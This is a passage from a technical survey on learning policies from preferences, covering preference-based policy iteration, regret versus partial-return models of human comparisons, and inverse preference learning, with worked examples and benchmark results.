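| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

Nine actions form 36 pairs. On the pendulum task, an average state produced about 20 preferences when every pair counted and about two when the algorithm required a clear winner.

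Fürnkranz and colleagues plotted success rate against the total number of simulated steps, which depends on the number of states and the length of each run as well as the number of rollouts. They did not report success separately for each number of rollouts. Preference-based policy iteration typically needed fewer steps to reach a given success rate, and its advantage was clearest when there were many actions.

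A further test on the five-action pendulum compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state. For the same number of preferences, the results were about as good as with all five actions, but the test needed more simulation. Trying five actions in each of two states gives up to 20 preferences, while using the same number of rollouts to try two actions in each of five states gives at most five. The better choice therefore depends on whether rollouts or comparisons take more effort. If a person had to make every comparison, testing only two actions per state would add little to the total effort.

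### Choosing a drug dose without a reward

The pendulum and the car had ordinary numerical rewards, and the algorithm derived its preferences from average returns. The second case study used no reward. Its task was the simulated cancer treatment that Busa-Fekete and colleagues later used, with the same preference rule, which put survival first, then toxicity and tumour size. An earlier reward-based approach to this problem had needed four thresholds and eight scores.

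The policy chose one of four doses each month for six months. In the simulation, shrinking the tumour conflicts with limiting toxicity. For a patient who starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month on the highest dose shrinks the tumour to about 0.98 but raises toxicity to 1.25. The lowest dose reduces toxicity to 0.17 but lets the tumour grow to about 2.06. The risk of death rises with the sum of tumour size and toxicity.

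Training used 1,000 simulated patients. For every pair of doses in a state, the algorithm generated ten pairs of trajectories and applied a *sign test* to check whether one dose won more often than chance would explain. At a significance level of 0.1, a one-sided test requires at least eight wins out of ten. If the rule leaves many trajectory pairs undecided, the algorithm may record no preference between the two doses, and training continues with the other dose pairs.

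On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any of the four fixed doses or a dose chosen at random each month. No random assignment of patients to the fixed doses could achieve both lower toxicity and smaller tumours than the learned policy. However, none of these alternatives adjusts the dose to the patient's condition. The experiment shows that the method can learn a useful treatment policy from incomplete preferences, but not that it does better than reinforcement learning with a reward.

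### Computed preferences and human ones

In both studies, a program rather than a person produced the preferences, calculating them from returns in the first and from toxicity, tumour size and survival in the second. Fürnkranz and colleagues had considered using human judgements from chess games in which experts had marked moves with symbols ranging from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. They had not yet used these annotations because their algorithm generates new comparisons in every round, while the annotations cover a fixed set of games.

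In preference-based policy iteration, "pulling beats jiggling" means that pulling leads to better results *if the current policy takes over afterwards*. The preference can reverse when the policy improves, so the algorithm discards its old comparisons and runs new rollouts. People who compare actions may instead assume that good decisions will follow. A chess expert who praises a sacrifice, for example, probably assumes strong moves afterwards, even if the learning program would fail to play them. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses human comparisons of two actions under this kind of assumption. In its model, the probability of each answer depends on the difference between the actions' advantages under the optimal policy.

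### Resets, rollouts and the number of actions

The algorithm has to return to exactly the same state before each rollout. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real drawer, someone would have to reposition the arm and the drawer 15 times to fill in the table above. Cheng and colleagues call access to such a simulator a strong assumption. One follow-up, *EPMC* (2013), uses Monte Carlo methods that do not require a model of the environment.

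Resets are still useful where they are easy to do. In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) restored saved states of the sliding-tile game 2048 and tried every move four times, each time letting a frozen vision-language model continue for up to ten decisions in all. In one state, moving left and moving right both earned 24 points immediately, but over the full ten decisions moving right gained an average of 144 points and moving left 67. Training on 1,024 such states raised the models' average progress on 170 tasks in 34 games by 13 to 29 percentage points. The method rescales score gains to between 0 and 1 instead of ranking the moves, so it preserves how much better one move is than another. It requires saved states and does not directly support continuous actions.

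The largest pendulum setting uses 200 states, 17 actions and 200 rollouts of each action in each state, for a total of 680,000 rollouts per round. If each rollout lasted the maximum 150 seconds, a physical pendulum would have to run continuously for more than three years to complete one round.

Label ranking also requires a finite list of actions. The pairwise version needs a classifier for every pair of actions, so 17 actions require 136 classifiers. A robot arm with seven joints, each of which can move forwards, move backwards or stay still, has 2,187 possible actions, which would require almost 2.4 million classifiers. Fürnkranz and colleagues advise against the pairwise version for very large action sets, mainly because of the memory it takes.

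### When preferences conflict

Counting wins can produce a cycle between actions, just as it can between whole policies, leaving no clear best action. Buffet and colleagues consider this a crucial problem. The theoretical part of the 2012 paper avoids cycles with a stricter rule, *stochastic dominance*. One policy dominates another if, for every possible result, it is at least as likely as the other to achieve that result or a better one.

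This rule does not rank the three drawer policies that beat each other in a cycle. Policy A opens the drawer by 9 cm a third of the time, which B never does, but B reaches at least 6 cm twice as often as A. Neither dominates the other, and the same is true of the other two pairs. All three count as optimal if no other policy dominates them. The cancer experiment compared actions by counting wins instead of using this rule, so the theory's protection against cycles does not apply to it.

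The label ranker always produces an order, even when the pairwise preferences form a cycle. Suppose pulling beats pushing with probability 0.9, pushing beats waiting with probability 0.6, and waiting beats pulling with probability 0.6. If the classifiers learn these probabilities, summing them for each action gives pulling 1.3 votes, waiting 1.0 and pushing 0.7. The policy therefore chooses pulling, even though waiting is preferred to it.

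This way of choosing selects what voting theory calls the *Borda winner*, the option with the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study an agent that selects two actions in every state it visits and observes only which one wins. They use the Borda score because a Borda winner always exists, even when preferences are cyclic or change over time. Their agent learns as it moves through the environment, without needing resets, but slowly. Its total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. At this rate, halving the average shortfall per episode takes about eight times as many episodes.

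A ranking of actions in one state also gives little information about the right action in another. A Q-function would propagate the value of opening the drawer back to gripping the handle, but Fürnkranz and colleagues had no equivalent for preferences. Even after ranking pulling above pausing once the gripper holds the handle, the algorithm needs separate rollouts to determine whether the arm should have reached for the handle in the first place. The researchers also left open when the best-ranked actions in individual states combine into an optimal policy.

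## What a human comparison measures: reward or advantage

When people choose between two short clips of a robot, they may judge only what happens in the clips, or they may also consider what is likely to happen afterward. Partial return, the usual score for a clip, counts only the rewards within it. If people judge how good the robot's decisions were, their choices give information about which actions are best, and an algorithm may be able to learn a policy from those choices without first fitting a reward model.

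### Two segments with the same sum of rewards

Suppose a robot moves along a row of seven cells with the goal at the right end. Every step costs 1 point, reaching the goal ends the episode, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The robot starts in the third cell from the left, four steps from the goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

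Under the optimal policy, the value of a cell is minus its distance from the goal. A first step to the right has an advantage of $(-1-3)-(-4) = 0$, and a first step to the left has an advantage of $(-1-5)-(-4) = -2$. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

| Segment | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Sum of optimal advantages | Regret |
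|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −4 | −2 | −6 | −4 | 4 |

Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a model based on partial return predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Most people would presumably choose the robot that is getting closer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a similar pair of segments to introduce the regret preference model. They define regret as

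$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where the star marks values under the optimal policy. With discounting, Hejna and colleagues write the preference model as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the optimal advantage in place of the reward. Optimal advantages are never positive, so people are more likely to choose the segment whose total advantage is closer to zero. In the example, the robot that approaches the goal is preferred with probability $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) prints the formula with a minus sign in front of each advantage, which would make the segment with the worse decisions the more likely choice.

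If actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is the value of its starting state minus the sum of its partial return and the value of its ending state. Regret therefore accounts for where the robot started and ended up, as well as the rewards in the clip. For two complete episodes from the same start, the extra terms cancel, so the regret and partial-return models make the same prediction.

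With short clips, the worse segment can have the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalized within the clip, so the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return. Hejna and colleagues point out a similar problem with rewards that arrive only at the goal, because every segment that stops short of the goal scores zero.

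The two models also differ in how they account for luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, but a segment in which the ticket wins has a high partial return. Regret depends on the expected result of each action, so the purchase counts as equally bad whether the ticket wins or loses.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people's preferences in a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. It lost one or two points per step, depending on the road surface, while coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these rules, with points presented as dollars, and practised driving the van. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and removed workers who did poorly on a comprehension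 test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Since the researchers had taught everyone the reward function, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and compare them with the answers. Regret predicted answers held out from fitting better than partial return did, but neither model predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of 0.57 under regret and 0.54 under partial return.

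The values of the start and end states also affected people's answers, independently of partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more.

The researchers then hid the reward function from the algorithm, learned a new one from the answers under each model, and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the segment pairs to help the partial return model, and without those pairs, the policies learned with that model did worse than random driving.

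This pipeline still had two stages, and the regret model made the first one harder. Calculating regret requires the optimal values for the current reward estimate, which changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues approximated these values with a set of policies prepared in advance, for a reward with only six features. The method was slower than fitting partial return, and its training loss was unstable.

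### What unlimited answers would reveal

The study also compared how much the answers would reveal if people followed each model exactly. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the two functions differ.

The regret model is identifiable, meaning that the probabilities of the human's answers determine the optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces all these probabilities must rank the segments in the same order. The segments at the top of this ranking have zero regret and contain only optimal actions, so together they determine which actions are optimal in each state.

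Partial return can fail this test even with unlimited answers. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy. In the row of cells, adding 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. This can happen in any task whose episodes vary in length.

When outcomes depend on chance, even perfectly consistent answers based on partial return can also fail to show which action is best. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble averages 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the winning reward were 9, the gamble would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Someone who judges by partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their answers do not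 show whether to gamble. Someone who judges by regret prefers both gambling segments to the safe one when the winning reward is 11, even the one that lost, and prefers the safe segment when it is 9. Occasional inconsistency makes answers based on partial return more informative, because how often they depart from the ranking indicates how large the differences in return are.

If each segment has only one step, the partial return is a single reward and does not depend on the discount factor, so preferences based on it contain no information about how much later rewards matter. Regret includes the value of what follows, so it depends on the discount factor even for a single step.

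In simulations on 100 random versions of the delivery game, each model generated its own answers and learned from them. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. Because the answers were simulated, this result shows how informative regret-based answers would be but doesn't test how closely people follow the model.

### Influencing how people answer

If regret-based answers are more informative, encouraging people to judge by regret may help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same delivery game. Showing people the partial return or regret of each segment shifted their answers towards the displayed quantity. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked and, unlike the display, did not require the researchers to know the reward for the task being learned.

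Training for partial return carried over to a second game with a spaceship, but training for regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, because the untrained group in the spaceship game already followed the regret model fairly closely, and more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model.

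Changing the question had a smaller effect. Compared with a neutral question about which path people preferred, asking which had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" shifted them slightly towards regret, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only nine people answered each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

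People trained to judge by partial return followed that preference model more closely than untrained people did, but their answers led to worse policies when the algorithm assumed partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. The experiments also suggest that no single formula describes all human comparisons, because people's answers depend partly on the instructions and the interface.

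### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most two-stage pipelines assume that people judge by partial return, and they often work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, investigated what these pipelines learn if people judge by regret instead. In that case, the first stage fits a number to each step that approximates the optimal advantage, and the second stage treats that number as a reward.

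This mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. In the row of cells, every step towards the goal would earn 0 and every step away would earn −2. The best possible total from any cell is 0, which the robot gets only by heading straight for the goal. The same reasoning applies to any task and any discount factor, so the optimal policies stay the same.

Using advantages as rewards can speed up learning. Under the true reward, a step in either direction gives a reward of −1, and the robot has to discover later that one of them was a mistake. The mistaken step has a lower advantage, so the robot can tell the two apart immediately. In 100 simulated grid tasks, the reinforcement learning algorithm Q-learning needed less experience with learned advantages than with the true reward. However, the advantages were learned from 100,000 error-free comparisons.

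Learned advantages are less reliable when the highest one in a state is not zero. The comparisons do not determine this number, because they would be the same if a constant were added to every advantage. If the constant is 1.5, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Moving back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip, so an agent that maximises its total reward never finishes. An agent that takes the action with the highest number in each cell still goes straight to the goal, since the constant does not change the order of the actions.

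Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, and performance differed in only 75. They had predicted that an agent would avoid ending an episode if it could gain reward by looping, and would seek the end if every loop lost reward. The direction of the difference matched this prediction in 73 of the 75 runs, and both methods were near-optimal in the other two.

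Including segments that continue after the episode has ended, with the robot remaining in a final state where it earns nothing, reduces the problem. These segments give the algorithm a reference point for zero and move the highest number in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Subtracting the highest number in each state would remove the problem completely, but it could change the optimal policy if people had actually judged by partial return, so Knox and colleagues advise against it.

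These results help explain why pipelines based on partial return can succeed even if people do not judge that way. Their reward models may contain information about future progress that makes reinforcement learning easier. Christiano and colleagues also used fixed-length episodes, so a constant error could not affect when the agent stopped. Language model training, a related case, usually treats each response as a complete task and ignores later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, but it makes sense if they are advantages, which already take later consequences into account. Knox and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on partial return, because the resulting errors often bias an agent towards ending a task too early or too late.

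If the learned numbers are advantages, the second stage is unnecessary, since the agent can choose the action with the highest advantage. Contrastive preference learning replaces the advantage with the log-probability of the action under the policy, so the comparisons train the policy itself.

### Raters who do not know the best behaviour

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when people lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a mistaken belief can mislead an algorithm that relies on the model. Suppose a person believes that the row of cells wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears at the goal on the right. The person prefers moving two cells left to moving two cells right, because they believe the first would put the robot one step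 from the goal and the second would leave it two steps away. An algorithm that uses the true layout, and assumes the person knows it, infers that something at the left end is valuable.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring segments by *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the value of the final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The person who believes in the shortcut scores the left segment $-2-1=-3$ and the right segment $-2-2=-4$, and so chooses the left one with probability 0.73. Because the algorithm fits $r$ and $V$ together, it can fit this choice with a high estimate of $V$ at the end of the left segment and still learn that each step has a reward of $-1$. The method also works if people judge by partial return, because $V$ can be zero everywhere. It can still fail if people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs.

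In a simulated five-by-five grid, the method recovered the same reward from two artificial raters, only one of which assumed that the grid wrapped around at its edges. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, over eight times as many as people gave in the 2022 delivery study. Comparing segments that end in the same state makes learning faster because the value estimates cancel out. The method learns a separate reward function, so the agent still needs a second stage to obtain a policy.

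Assmus and colleagues also object that people may not know the optimal policy, but their alternative does not require a reward model. They assume that people add up the rewards in the segment and then estimate how well *the policy they are watching* would do next. For a segment of $L$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ estimates the Q-function of that policy at the last step, with a limited error. Their algorithm, SP3O, uses comparisons of this kind to update the policy directly.

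Suppose the robot arm reaches for the drawer handle, but its current policy nearly always lets go before pulling. A person who judges by regret gives the arm full credit for reaching, because a competent policy would go on to open the drawer. Under the model of Assmus and colleagues, the person gives it little credit, because this arm is unlikely to succeed. The person could therefore judge the same clip differently after the policy improves, as in preference-based policy iteration.

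Assmus and colleagues argue that people can learn to predict what a policy will do next as they watch it, which may be easier than knowing the best behaviour in every state. Their experiments do not test this. In the robot simulations, a program generated the preferences. It used the rewards from the rest of each rollout as its estimate of what would follow, whereas a person watching a short clip would have to guess.

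## Replacing the reward with a Q-function: inverse preference learning

*Inverse preference learning* (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh introduced in 2023, keeps the older assumption that people judge a segment by its partial return, but it trains a Q-function on the comparisons instead of a reward network. Whenever the training loss requires a step's reward, IPL calculates it from the Q-function.

### Calculating rewards from Q-values

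The implicit reward of a step comes from running the equation for the Q-function backwards:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Suppose the robot arm pulls the drawer handle. The pull has a Q-value of 5, the next state has a value of 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The implicit reward of the pull is $5 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1.4$.

For a fixed policy, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) had already used this correspondence in *IQ-Learn* to imitate an expert, by training a Q-function whose implicit rewards were high for the expert's actions. This method can't identify the expert's actual reward function, though, because adding a different constant to the Q-values in each state changes the implicit rewards but not the imitating policy or its fit to the demonstrations (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

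Hejna and Sadigh apply the formula to comparisons. They put the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the output of a reward network:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \left[Q(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \gamma V(s^1_{t+1})\right]}{\exp \sum_t \left[Q(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \gamma V(s^1_{t+1})\right] + \exp \sum_t \left[Q(s^2_t,a^2_t) - \gamma V(s^2_{t+1})\right]}.$$

A segment containing only the pull has a score of 1.4. Another one-step segment might also have a Q-value of 5 but lead to a state with value 5, so its score is $5 - 4.5 = 0.5$. The model predicts that a person prefers the pull with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.9}) \approx 0.71$. The two actions are equally good in the long run, but more of the pull's value comes from within the segment.

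### The training loop

The values in the formula should belong to the best policy. With the values of a poor policy, the Q-function could reproduce every answer and still describe poor behaviour. IPL therefore improves its value estimates while it fits the comparisons. In the main experiments, each round of training had four steps:

1. The algorithm draws eight labelled pairs of segments, and 256 single steps from the recorded data that nobody has compared.
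2. It calculates the implicit rewards from the current $Q$ and $V$. It then adjusts $Q$ to lower the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large implicit rewards.
3. It adjusts $V$ with IQL's lopsided loss.
4. It adjusts the policy to imitate the recorded actions with IQL's weights, $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$.

Suppose two actions are equally common in the data for one state and have Q-values of 5 and 3. Hejna and Sadigh set the lopsided loss's parameter to 0.7, which gives $V = 4.4$, above the average of 4. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that, in IQL, $V$ approaches the highest Q-value as this parameter approaches 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used for the robot-arm tasks, the better action gets a weight of 1.35 and the worse one 0.50.

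The policy does not affect the other networks in this version, so the algorithm could also train it after the others. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) credits P-IQL to the same paper as IPL. The main difference between the two methods is that IPL trains its Q-function directly on the comparisons instead of on the output of a finished reward network.

IPL still passes value backwards from later states to earlier actions, which is the core of dynamic programming. If the estimated value of the state after the pull rises from 4 to 5, the implicit reward of the pull falls from 1.4 to 0.5. If a reward of 1.4 still fits the comparisons best, training has to raise the Q-value to $1.4 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.9$, the same target an ordinary critic would use with a known reward of 1.4.

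Other reinforcement learning algorithms can supply the value update. One version of IPL uses the loss $e^z - z - 1$ with $z = (Q-V)/\alpha$, which comes from *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023). This loss is lowest when

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy. With $\alpha = 2$, the two actions above give $V \approx 4.24$, and a smaller $\alpha$ would move the estimate closer to 5. This version scored higher than the IQL version on some tasks and lower on others. It reached 80.4 against 73.6 on one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but 54.3 against 74.5 on another.

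### Why the implicit reward needs a penalty

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between equally long segments, but it changes the Q-function. An extra reward of 1 on every step adds $1/(1-\gamma)$ to every Q-value, which is 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with 0.99. In the drawer example, a Q-value of 15 and a next value of 14 give an implicit reward of $15 - 0.9 \times 14 = 2.4$. If all the other rewards also rise by 1, the new Q-function fits the answers exactly as well as the old one.

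A two-stage pipeline freezes the reward before the critic trains, so the critic has a fixed target even if the reward's additive constant is wrong. IPL has no such target, and its value updates push the estimates upwards. Because the preference loss does not penalize an increase that affects all rewards equally, the implicit rewards and the Q-values can keep rising together indefinitely.

Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by adding $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r_Q(s,a)^2]$ to the loss. The two one-step segments above have implicit rewards of 1.4 and 0.5, whose squares sum to 2.21. Raising both by 1 increases the sum to 8.01 without improving the prediction. For the same gap of 0.9, the sum is smallest at rewards of 0.45 and $-0.45$, so the penalty centres the rewards near zero. It also limits the gap between them, which could otherwise grow indefinitely if every answer agreed with the same ranking.

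The penalty also applies to steps that appear in no comparison. It is the only part of the loss that acts on $Q$ at those steps, and it pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma V(s')$, which corresponds to a reward of zero.

Removing the penalty lowered the score on all eight datasets in the main benchmark, and the average fell from 79 to 38. The score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on the first Hopper dataset and from 59.9 to 4.9 on a similar one for a two-legged walker. The exact strength of the penalty mattered much less, although Hejna and Sadigh used $\lambda = 0.5$ for the walking robots and 4 for the robot arm.

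IPL also has a convergence proof for problems small enough to store a separate reward for every state and action. The penalty turns the preference loss into a form of logistic regression with a single best solution, and IPL converges to the optimal policy for that solution if the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges. The proof requires a penalty on every possible state and action, but the experiments could apply it only to recorded ones. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) proved that, in imitation learning, a penalty of strength $c$ on both the expert's and the learner's data keeps the optimal implicit reward between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Their proof depends on having demonstrations, so the same limits may not hold when learning from comparisons.

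The designer can centre the rewards at a value other than zero. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) extends IPL to teams of agents and combines their Q-functions in a weighted sum. Its penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 - r$, is lowest at a reward of 1. Where episodes can end early, the choice of centre may affect whether an agent finishes a task or prolongs it.

### Results with human answers

The main benchmark used human comparisons from *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). Kim and colleagues labelled the pairs themselves, 100 or 500 per dataset, because they considered crowd workers' labels too noisy for control tasks. Four datasets come from simulated walking robots, and four come from people steering a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or move a can.

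Kim and colleagues had used these answers to test a transformer as a reward model. Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with that transformer and with their own tuned version of the standard two-stage baseline. Both pipelines trained their policies with IQL. A walking score of 100 matches an expert, and the arm scores are success rates in per cent. The number after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

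| Dataset | Preference Transformer | Tuned two-stage baseline | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
| Lift, proficient operators | 91.8 ± 5.9 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
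| Lift, mixed operators | 86.8 ± 6.0 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Can, proficient operators | 69.7 ± 5.9 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
| Can, mixed operators | 50.5 ± 6.5 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |

IPL beat the transformer on five of the eight datasets, and both averaged 79.2. The tuned baseline averaged 83.7 and had a higher mean score than IPL on six datasets, though most of these differences were small. Hejna and Sadigh treat small deficits as ties, so they count IPL as equal or better on six datasets. IPL's clear losses were on Hopper medium-expert and Walker medium-replay.

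Tuning greatly improved the baseline. Kim and colleagues had reported a score of 11.6 for a standard reward network on Hopper medium-replay, while the tuned version scored 70.2. Part of the improvement came from training on random sub-sections of the labelled segments, which IPL also does. A direct method can therefore look much better than the two-stage pipeline if the pipeline's reward network is poorly tuned.

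Hejna and Sadigh also emphasise that IPL's results varied less between runs. The average standard deviation was 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the tuned baseline. Almost all the difference comes from Hopper medium-replay, where the baseline's standard deviation was 35.0. On the other seven datasets, the averages were 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the baseline. When *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the Hopper medium-replay test, IPL's standard deviation was 20.3. These results do not show that removing the reward network makes training more consistent.

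The walking tasks are also a weak test of how well a method learns from the preferences. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid them in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* because earlier work had achieved high returns on this benchmark even with incorrect rewards.

### How much smaller the system becomes

IPL used 278,537 parameters, a fifth fewer than the two-stage baseline and less than a tenth of the transformer pipeline's total. The difference from the baseline is exactly the number of parameters in one small reward network.

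Hejna and Sadigh also tested a much smaller version of IPL with about 14,000 parameters. Besides the reward network, it drops the second critic and the value network, and it estimates the value of a state from the Q-value of the policy's own action. A two-stage baseline with layers of the same width needed 34,892 parameters, so they narrowed its layers to match IPL's total. On Drawer Open, with 500 comparisons, the small IPL succeeded in 89.8% of trials and the narrowed baseline in 13.4%. On Button Press, an easier task, the narrowed baseline did better, with 73.9% against 65.8%. The advantage on harder tasks shows that IPL can perform well with few parameters, but removing the reward network accounts for only part of the reduction in parameters.

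### From 500 to 4,000 comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of comparisons on five Meta-World tasks. They recorded 400 trajectories per task, a quarter of them from a noisy expert. The rest came from the expert policy for a different layout of the task, the expert policy for another task, and random actions. A program compared 25-step segments by their total true reward. IPL and the two-stage baseline trained only on the compared segments. Each cell shows IPL's success rate first and the baseline's second, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

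| Task | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 53.3 / 66.0 | 60.1 / 49.3 | 70.2 / 54.7 | 90.2 / 78.3 |
| Drawer Open | 62.1 / 65.9 | 78.7 / 87.2 | 89.5 / 89.7 | 96.6 / 94.6 |
| Sweep Into | 34.5 / 33.0 | 48.2 / 46.2 | 58.8 / 63.2 | 65.9 / 70.8 |
| Plate Slide | 52.9 / 54.6 | 55.8 / 57.2 | 55.4 / 23.9 | 54.9 / 55.2 |
| Assembly | 0.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 5.5 / 2.6 |

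IPL had the higher mean in 11 of the 20 cells, but four of these were for Assembly, which neither method learned. With 500 comparisons, IPL was behind on three tasks and averaged 41%, compared with 44% for the baseline. With 4,000, it averaged 63% and the baseline 60%. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that IPL can match the baseline without a reward network, but it gives no evidence that IPL needs fewer comparisons, which was one of the hoped-for benefits of dropping the reward model.

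The program's answers followed the partial-return assumption without error, which suits both methods. Kim and colleagues found that, on their own tasks, people often disagreed with such a program's answers, partly because it did not account for whether a robot was heading in the right direction.

### A reward that changes during training

The main weakness Hejna and Sadigh identify is that the implicit reward and the policy both keep changing during training. Suppose the value of the state after the pull rises from 4 to 4.5 while the Q-value of the pull stays at 5. The implicit reward falls from 1.4 to 0.95, although nobody has given a new answer. The next update to the Q-function has to correct this, which changes the value estimates again and shifts the weights on the actions the policy imitates. In P-IQL, the reward of a recorded step stays the same after the first stage.

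The learning curves showed this instability. IPL's performance often peaked well before the end of the million training steps, and on Hopper medium-replay its peak was higher than the transformer's final score of 84.5. Stopping at the peak would require test runs with a known measure of success, which a project that relies on human comparisons may not have. IPL removes the need to decide when to stop training a reward network, but its performance can still depend on when the whole process stops. This problem isn't visible in the Meta-World results for either method, because each score is the best point on an average learning curve.

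### What IPL inherits from the two-stage pipeline

Dynamic programming is unnecessary when a task has only one step. A language model's whole response to a prompt is often treated as a single action with no next state, so the implicit reward is the Q-value. Hejna and Sadigh show that in this case the Extreme Q-Learning version of IPL becomes Direct Preference Optimization, a method from the same year that trains a language model directly on pairs of responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the value of the starting state cancels out of the comparison. A robot's segments usually have many steps and different starting states, so IPL still has to estimate values.

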